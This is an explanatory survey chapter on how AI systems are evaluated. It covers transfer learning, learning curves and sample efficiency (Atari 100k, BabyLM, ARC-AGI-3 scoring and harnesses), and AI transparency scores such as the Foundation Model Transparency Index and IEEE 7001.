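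Fine-tuning allows that adjustment. The evaluator fine-tunes the network on a fixed number of labelled target examples and trains the same design from scratch on the same examples. Comparing the two controls for the amount of target data and the quality of the design. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) shows why the number of labels has to be fixed. They transferred networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image datasets. On photographs of 100 kinds of aircraft, ImageNet training helped when labels were scarce, but a network trained from scratch caught up at 16 examples per kind. With all the labels, their best network scored 89.0% after fine-tuning and 88.8% from scratch. On 196 models of car, it scored 93.3% and 92.7%.

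ImageNet contains more photographs of cars than the car set does, but sorts them into only 10 categories, such as sports cars, so training on it does little to teach a network to tell one model year from the next. Source training still saved time across the datasets, as fine-tuned networks came close to their best accuracy in about a seventeenth of the training steps.

A third test, common for language models, is to train a model further in one domain, such as mathematics, and measure its performance in other domains before and after. Comparing the two sets of scores controls for the model's earlier abilities. It does not separate transferred skill from side effects of training, such as learning to put answers in the format the grader accepts. Companies also seldom publish their training data, so the model may already have been trained on the other domains.

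### Do more accurate image networks transfer better?

Kornblith, Shlens and Le compared 16 network designs whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They trained every network with the same settings and converted accuracies to logits before averaging over the 12 target tasks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and target accuracy was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning. On this evidence, developers who want a network to transfer well need only improve its ImageNet accuracy.

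The correlation for frozen features disappeared in the public versions of the networks, which various developers had trained in their own ways. Four common training choices caused this. Together they changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they lowered frozen-feature accuracy on other tasks by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 designs with the worst.

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) followed this up by keeping the design fixed and changing the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. The standard loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). *Label smoothing* trains the network to give every wrong answer a little probability, a *logit penalty* discourages large logits, and *cosine softmax* compares only the directions of the features. The frozen-feature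 averages below are calculated from the published scores on eight target tasks.

| Loss | ImageNet | Other tasks, frozen features | Other tasks, fine-tuned | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.0% | 76% | 86.2% | 0.35 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 74% | 86.3% | 0.42 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 71% | 86.2% | 0.60 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 66% | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 48% | 85.6% | 0.85 |

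All of the alternatives except squared error beat the standard loss on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, and all of them gave worse frozen features. The last column points to the explanation that Kornblith, Chen and colleagues propose:

class separation = 1 − (average distance between images in the same category) / (average distance between any two images)

Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images' features within a category to the average distance overall. If those averages are 0.3 and 0.5, class separation is 0.4. At high separation, the network gives nearly the same features to every image in a category. This makes categories easy to tell apart but discards differences within them that another task may depend on. For example, ImageNet groups together sports cars of different makes that the car dataset puts in separate categories. Accuracy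 on the car dataset fell from 60.3% with the standard loss to 36.7% with cosine softmax. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, it fell only from 92.0% to 91.1%. Of those breeds, 25 are also ImageNet categories, so the network had already been trained to tell most of them apart.

The researchers also varied class separation within a single loss, cosine softmax, by changing the temperature used in training. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but cut accuracy on the cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. Raising it further to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but cut accuracy on the cars to 25.7%. Up to a point, then, higher ImageNet accuracy comes with worse transfer. Beyond that point, raising the temperature reduces transfer without improving ImageNet accuracy, and a developer who tracked only ImageNet accuracy would not notice the loss.

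With fine-tuning, most of the conflict disappears. The best loss beat the standard one by 0.2 points on average, which could be due to chance. The losses differed mainly in their effect on the last few layers of the network, which fine-tuning changes heavily. Squared error therefore appears to harm transfer severely when the features are frozen, but very little when the network is fine-tuned. The losses also differed much less under distribution shift, where the categories stay the same, than with frozen features on new tasks.

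These results come from networks of moderate size. Training data with many more categories might weaken the conflict by forcing a network to keep finer distinctions. Kornblith and colleagues cite two later studies that used very large training sets. Those studies found that a stronger penalty on the last layer, one of the changes that had hurt transfer from ImageNet, helped on some new tasks when there were few labels. This may be because those tasks shared categories with the training data, but nobody had yet tested that explanation.

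### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers of language models have put much of their effort into mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks, four that need other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, many of which got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

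Those models differ in size, data and much else, so the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, with or without long reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for a correct final answer. The table gives scores averaged from the individual results.

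| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a *Transferability Index*. For each benchmark they take the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, and average it within each group. The index is then

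index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive value is supposed to show that skill carried over, but the index is a ratio with the gain in mathematics as its denominator, so a small gain there inflates it. The version trained on short solutions has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, by far the highest of the three, mostly because it improved very little at mathematics.

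Relative gains also give too much weight to benchmarks where the model started badly. On ACPBench, a planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 69 in all three versions, a relative gain of more than 500% that outweighs the other results. Applying the formula to the published scores gives 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for supervised training with long reasoning, which suggests equal transfer (the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6). But on the other three reasoning benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised scores by 9.5 points on average, and supervised training by only 0.9. The point differences on each benchmark are more informative here than the index.

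The difference is clearest on tasks that need little reasoning, where both supervised versions show strong negative transfer. It is less clear that they lost any ability, because the version trained on long reasoning fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on a test of spotting invented facts, and a score that low may mean it often failed to answer in an accepted form. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens in a supervised model's response had changed rank relative to the original model's predictions, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", compared with 14 tokens for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised model had apparently learned to deliberate even when the task didn't call for it.

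In the experiment, supervised training taught the model to imitate another model's writing, while reinforcement learning used text the model wrote itself. The harm may therefore come from imitating unfamiliar text rather than from supervised training as such.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Measuring transfer directly takes an experiment for every pair of tasks, and 63 tasks make 3,906 ordered pairs. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, take a different approach. They predict whether a model will succeed at an unseen task from the abilities that the task requires. Zhou and colleagues published a version in *Nature* in 2026, and the figures here are from the preprint. The method has four steps:

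1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. The model under study answers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. A *random forest*, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, learns to predict from the 19 numbers whether this model will get a question right.
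4. GPT-4o rates the questions of a new task, and the random forest predicts the model's result on each.

The ratings also yield an ability score, which is roughly the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. A model that scores 2 in logic will probably fail a question that requires level 4, even if its science score is high.

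Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models. The table gives AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models. For comparison, the researchers also trained predictors on the text of the questions.

| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Fine-tuned language model | Simple word statistics |
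|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the predictor would score 0.5, because the prediction would be the same for every question. The ratings' scores fall less than those of the other two methods as the questions become less familiar, which suggests that the ratings capture something common to the tasks. They are also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

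The ability scores bear on Huan and colleagues' question. Reasoning models did better than other models at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. Some of them had learned by supervised training on another model's reasoning, so the benefit of that method is not always limited to mathematics. But only about 300 questions tested understanding of other people, and the models differ in more than their reasoning.

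The predictions got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 got 84% of the questions right, there were few failures to learn from, and today's models would presumably provide even fewer. The benchmarks also overlap too little in their demands to cover every combination that a new task might require. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (an average correlation of 0.86), but the ratings cover only text, and nobody has shown that the 18 scales include every ability that matters. The method also describes only a model's current abilities, so finding out whether more training in mathematics would improve its answers about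 law still requires a transfer experiment.

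## How can the experience a system needs in order to learn be measured?

In the aircraft experiment of the previous section, ImageNet training helped a network that had only a few labelled photographs of each aircraft, but the benefit shrank as the number of labels grew. Measuring this change takes more than one test score, so evaluators plot a *learning curve*, a graph of a system's score against the amount of data or experience it has had. To draw one, an evaluator trains the same learner on, for instance, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and gives it the same test each time. For a system that learns by acting, as in a video game, the evaluator usually counts actions instead of examples and records the score during training.

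### Three numbers from one curve

Researchers usually reduce the curve to one of three numbers:

- The *samples needed to reach a threshold* are the fewest examples with which the learner reaches a chosen score.
- The *score at a fixed budget* is the learner's score after a set number of examples.
- The *area under the curve*, divided by the curve's width, is the average score over a range of training sizes.

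Suppose learner A reaches 80% accuracy after 100 examples and levels off at 85%. Learner B reaches only 60% after 100 examples, but its accuracy rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in data, reaching 95% after 100,000.

| Examples | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 95% |

The curves cross at about 14,000 examples. A clinic that can label only a few hundred scans should choose A, although B has the higher final accuracy. A company with 100,000 labelled scans should choose B. If the systems are instead compared by how many examples they need to reach a given accuracy, the ranking depends on the threshold chosen. A needs 100 examples to reach 80% and B needs about 5,200, but B reaches 90% with about 37,000 and A never does.

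The area under the curve depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, nine-tenths of the width lies above 10,000 examples, so B has the higher average, 90% against 85%. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same width, A has the higher average, about 84% against 77.5%.

Real learning curves often cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites an experiment in which they crossed in 15 of 36 cases, and warns that some crossings appear only with large samples. Because the better learner can change with sample size, *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) recommends that benchmarks test several sizes. It also collects cases where more data made a learner worse. Such a learner can reach a performance threshold and then fall below it again, so the number of samples needed to reach it can be misleading.

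The choice of measure matters even for a single training run. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains game-playing systems for 200 million frames and takes its main scores from the last tenth of training. It also reports the area under the whole learning curve, which reflects how early a system learns.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A learning curve doesn't show what a learner knew at the start. The AI researcher François Chollet made this prior knowledge, or *priors*, central to his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that a measure of intelligence must control for both priors and experience (Chollet, 2019). Otherwise, developers can use unlimited data or built-in rules to produce high skill in a system that generalises very little.

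He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the *generalisation difficulty*, which is roughly how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. Without its weights for different tasks and training histories, his formula amounts to

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

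Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with the same generalisation difficulty. The first has 90 units of priors and needs 10 units of experience, while the second has 10 units of priors and needs 60 units of experience. The first looks better on a learning curve because it needed a sixth of the experience, but the second scores higher on Chollet's ratio because its priors and experience total 70 units rather than 100.

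Evaluators can measure skill with a test and count examples or actions, but they cannot exactly compute priors, experience or difficulty as Chollet defines them. His definitions use algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that program. A count of examples only approximates experience in his sense, because ten near-identical examples may teach less than two different ones.

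The main practical criticism is therefore that the definition's terms can be quantified in different ways. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) makes this point while accepting the definition. Two evaluators who chose different proxies could rank the same systems differently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker raises a philosophical objection. The speaker agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. Sample efficiency is worth measuring whether or not it is called intelligence.

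Test designers handle the uncomputable terms by holding some of them fixed. Atari 100k and BabyLM fix the amount of experience, while the ARC tests are also designed to limit which priors are useful.

### Atari 100k

Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives a learning program 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. As *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains, this amounts to 400,000 frames, because each action normally lasts for four. At 60 frames a second, that is just under two hours of play. To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers use

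human-normalised score = (system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the human reference. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), the best of four systems on the game Alien averaged 1,204.5 points. Random play scored 184.8 and the human reference was 7,128, so the system's normalised score was about 15%. On Amidar it was about 16%.

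The mean and median scores across games can differ widely. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% but a median of 71.3%, so the system scored well below the human reference on at least half the games. A few games with low human scores can pull the mean up. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a human score of 12.1 for Boxing, against 0.1 for random play. A system that scored 100 there would have a normalised score of about 830%, which alone would add 32 percentage points to the mean over 26 games.

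The choice of average can also reverse a ranking. In *DyMoDreamer*'s comparison, the system DIAMOND beat another system, STORM, on the mean (146% to 126.7%) but lost on the median (37% to 58.4%). Many researchers now add the *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the results. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also counts the games on which a system beats the human score.

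That human score is a modest standard. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference player as someone with two hours of practice, and puts the average of human world records at 123,000% on the same scale. Other papers call the players professionals. Either way, the players already knew what a ball or a maze was, while the programs usually start from random settings, so equal playing time doesn't mean equal experience.

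### BabyLM

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on a limited amount of text, because children learn from far less language than these models do. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still do worse than people on many tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes the challenge's grammar tests and its two main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. The first round drew more than 30 submissions.

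A word budget makes it easier to compare models with one another than with children. Children hear words while they see, touch and talk to people. They also hear each sentence once, whereas a model can read the same text many times unless the rules forbid it. The organisers have since added tracks for images, for several languages, and for small models that interact with a larger one. The last track creates a new difficulty because the larger model may have learned from far more text than the budget allows and can pass on some of what it learned.

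### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A system chooses an action, sees the result, and must work out both the rules and the goal, because it gets no instructions. Each game has several levels, and the early ones are meant to be easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, gives the score for level l as

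Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ)²

Here aₗ is the number of actions the system used and hₗ is the human baseline. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. It ranks those who finished a level by their number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, or the higher count of the middle two. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs ten times as many would get 1%, but in practice the foundation stops a system at five times the human median to save money.

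The score for a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, is

E = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l × Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l )

Later levels count for more, and the first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system completes the first four of five levels, matching the human baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%, even though it completed 80% of the levels.

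The paper gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows 132%. A level completed very quickly can therefore offset a slow one by more than the stated maximum would allow.

The foundation included a game if at least two of the ten people finished it. A typical person would therefore not finish every game, even though the foundation says people can solve 100% of them. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete that level.

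### Results in 2026, and the two harnesses

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps off the internet. The foundation now reports results with two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to a test.

| Model and month of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
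| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch, 0.50%. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026* on results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

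With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. Two months before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

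The harness mattered more than how much Astra reasoned. Developers can set its reasoning effort at six levels, from "none" to "max".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At every level, the Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost. Astra could evidently learn the games, but it often failed to carry what it had learned from one move to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

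The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because all the models play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

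The foundation also runs a competition for open-source systems on another 55 hidden games. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. Competitors may build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so this score isn't comparable with those in the table.

### What counts as experience?

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation hoped that the benchmark would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. By ARC-AGI-3's count, Astra is more efficient than the people it was tested against. By BabyLM's count, language models are far less efficient than people, since a trillion words of training data is 10,000 times as many as a child needs. The two results are compatible because ARC-AGI-3 starts counting when a system first sees a game, while BabyLM starts before a model has learned anything.

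Starting the count late leaves out all earlier training, including any practice on similar games. If a company trained a model on thousands of invented grid games, the model would need fewer actions in a new one, and its score would rise even if it had not become better at learning. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are deliberately unlike its public ones, which makes such practice less useful. But action counts can't separate the effect of better learning from that of more relevant training in the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on the Standard harness.

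Training a system from scratch avoids this problem. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network this way on about 1,000 static ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the test set. Vakde compares it only with systems trained in a similar way, leaving out large language models and methods that rely on large amounts of artificial data. Training from scratch is a cleaner test of a learning method, but it has no human equivalent, because people always bring some experience to a puzzle.

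People also owe some of their abilities to evolution. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make this matter less by requiring only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. People get this knowledge from evolution and childhood, and a model has to get it from training, but the test doesn't count the experience either needed to acquire it. This is fair if pretraining is the model's equivalent of evolution. If pretraining is closer to childhood and schooling, an evaluator who counts it should also count the person's upbringing. Nobody has a common unit for adding a person's years of life, or their ancestors' experience, to a few minutes of play.

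The amount of earlier training matters less to someone who only wants to use the system. A company that wants a finished model to learn its software needs to know how many more attempts the model will take, while a researcher comparing learning methods has to count the earlier training too.

Developers can also put their own experience into a system's tools. In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several systems with self-reported scores of 99% to 100% on 25 public games, while the best official score was 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. ARC Prize illustrates the problem with a program that replays people's moves. It scores 100% on the public games without learning anything, because people had all of the experience.

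Tools that help a model with some games don't always help with new ones. The foundation tested a harness from Duke University whose designers had seen only three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another.

Atari researchers face a smaller version of this problem, because a budget of 100,000 actions doesn't count what developers have learned about a game. In Freeway, a player scores only after crossing a whole road, which random moves almost never achieve within that budget. *DyMoDreamer* therefore made its system's choices much less random in that game alone.

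These budgets also leave out computing time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3's rules don't penalize reasoning. A system can consider thousands of plans between moves and still get full marks. This rule makes sense where mistakes are dangerous or experience is scarce, but less so where computing is the main expense.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Astra's price covers chips, buildings and profit as well as power, so a fair comparison would set the brain's energy use against the electricity used by Astra's computers.

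## How can openness about an AI system be scored?

Transparency scores measure how much developers disclose about their models, including the training data. Outsiders would need to see that data to tell whether a model learned a new game quickly or had already been trained on similar ones.

A developer can disclose information about the data, the model and the outcomes. The data information includes where the training text came from and who labelled it. The model information covers the model's design, the computing power used to train it, its test results and its known failures. Outcomes include who uses the model, what they use it for and what harm follows its release.

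Different people need different information about an AI system. A patient using a diagnostic chatbot needs to know which diseases it tends to miss. An auditor may need to read the training data, but the public should not see it if it contains medical records. A regulator needs to hear about a security weakness before the developer has fixed it, but telling everyone then could help attackers.

Transparency is harder to measure because the word has several meanings. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 63 publications using seven principles from European Union guidelines. The transparency principle covers both keeping records of how a system makes decisions and explaining those decisions to users. They found a need for standard criteria, but also significant barriers to agreeing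 on them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known score counts disclosures only. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies that make *foundation models*, the broadly trained models on which chatbots and other products run. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the latest edition, which has four steps:

1. **Indicators.** The researchers write 100 yes-or-no questions, with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and effects.
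2. **Evidence.** Each company has about four weeks to submit a report on all 100 indicators, which may include facts it has never published. Seven of the 23 companies contacted did so. For six others, the researchers searched websites, technical papers and regulatory filings themselves, with help from an AI agent.
3. **Scoring.** Two researchers independently score each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each "yes" earns one point.
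4. **Response.** The companies see their scores and have a week to reply with corrections or new disclosures. This raised the average score by 9.7 points, and one company, AI21 Labs, gained 19.

The large gains in the last step suggest that a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the process. Companies that don't take part may also lose points because nobody finds the right document. The AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and it missed information they had found for eight.

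Another weakness is that every item counts equally. A company earns one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for measuring how much its training data overlap with its tests. The overlap matters much more to anyone reading the test results, but none of the 13 companies disclosed it adequately.

### Why the average fell in 2025

| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
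|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | above 14 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 14 |

Scores rose in 2024 because developers became more open. The indicators stayed the same, and developers published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Much of this happened because the researchers had begun asking developers for reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of the 19 developers contacted supplied one.

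The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged. They replaced 55 and made 36 more by altering, splitting or merging others. They also made some requirements stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) included four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

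Of the nine companies scored in both years, IBM and Writer improved their scores and the other seven fell. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its loss. Meta submitted a report in both years and faced the same new indicators as Amazon, so stricter indicators alone are unlikely to explain why it lost so much more than Amazon. However, the new indicators may have suited some companies better than others.

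Individual disclosures give the clearest evidence that companies changed their conduct. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it published none of these. Fewer companies than before described the stages of their models' training. A fairer test of the trend would compare the same nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators, though these cover only a small part of what a company might disclose.

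### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, published IEEE 7001 in March 2022. The draft defined transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder", as quoted in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Under this definition, a system can be transparent to one group of people and not to another.

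The draft standard IEEE P7001 sets a separate scale of transparency levels for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021). *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the levels as measurable and testable, so an assessor can determine objectively which ones a system meets.

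The standard applies to driverless cars and care robots, and *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that it also addresses chatbots used for medical diagnosis. A clinic might build such a chatbot on IBM's Granite 3.3, for which IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, 28 of the 30 model points and 33 of the 36 downstream points. The two model points it missed, which no company earned, are for the overlap between training and test data and for tests of the model's safeguards that outsiders could repeat.

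The index scores IBM and Granite, but not the clinic or its chatbot. An assessor using IEEE 7001 would examine the chatbot and give it a level for each group. The simplified scales below are invented and cover two of the groups. The standard's own definitions are more detailed.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No information | No records |
| 1 | A written guide to what the chatbot does | A record of every conversation |
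| 2 | An explanation of any answer on request | The record, plus the model version and settings |
| 3 | Answers to "what would you advise if…?" | All of this, plus a way to replay the conversation |

Suppose the chatbot comes with a guide and explains its answers on request, but the clinic deletes every conversation when it ends. The chatbot reaches level 2 for users and level 0 for investigators. If it gave a patient dangerous advice, nobody could later establish what it had said. Keeping the conversations would raise the investigators' level to 1 or 2, but would somewhat reduce patients' privacy. It would not change IBM's score of 95.

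Suppose the clinic replaces Granite with xAI's Grok 3. The index score drops from 95 to 14, but the levels for users and investigators need not change. A safety certification agency would probably have a harder job, because xAI shares no information about its training data, the risks of its model or its steps to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The index is therefore more useful for comparing companies before choosing a model, while the IEEE levels are more useful for deciding whether a finished product gives each group what it needs. However, a chatbot could reach level 2 on the scale above with false explanations, so checking whether an explanation is true requires a separate test.

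### Published facts can be false or useless

Critics of disclosure scores mainly object that they count what a company publishes, whether or not it is true or useful. IBM earned a point for stating that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Scorers can confirm that IBM published the figure, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such costs very hard to estimate.

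Readers may also learn little from a true disclosure. Meta reported that training caused 1,999 tons of location-based greenhouse gas emissions, but zero tons under a method that accounts for its renewable energy purchases. A reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the effect on the environment. Under the 2025 rules, a company can even earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming the firm that has it. This is fair to a company that rents its computers, but the public still doesn't learn how much energy the computers used.

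Defenders of disclosure reply that outsiders can verify what companies publish. The simplest way is for a company to release a test's code and prompts so that anyone can repeat it. Companies earn credit for this on the index. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what others would need to reproduce them. Only IBM released the equivalent material for tests of risk.

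Checking other claims requires access to a company's records. Suppose a company has 60 points, one for each disclosure, and an auditor picks 20 of the disclosures at random and finds that three are false. This suggests that about 51 of the 60 are true. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company that chose it could leave out its weakest claims.

The case for outside evaluators is old. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that companies write and grade their own tests. In September 2026, executives of six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

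Access alone does not make a claim reliable. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point, and the article raises the question of how to ensure that the results of access are useful. One difficulty is that a correct test result may not apply elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, says it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

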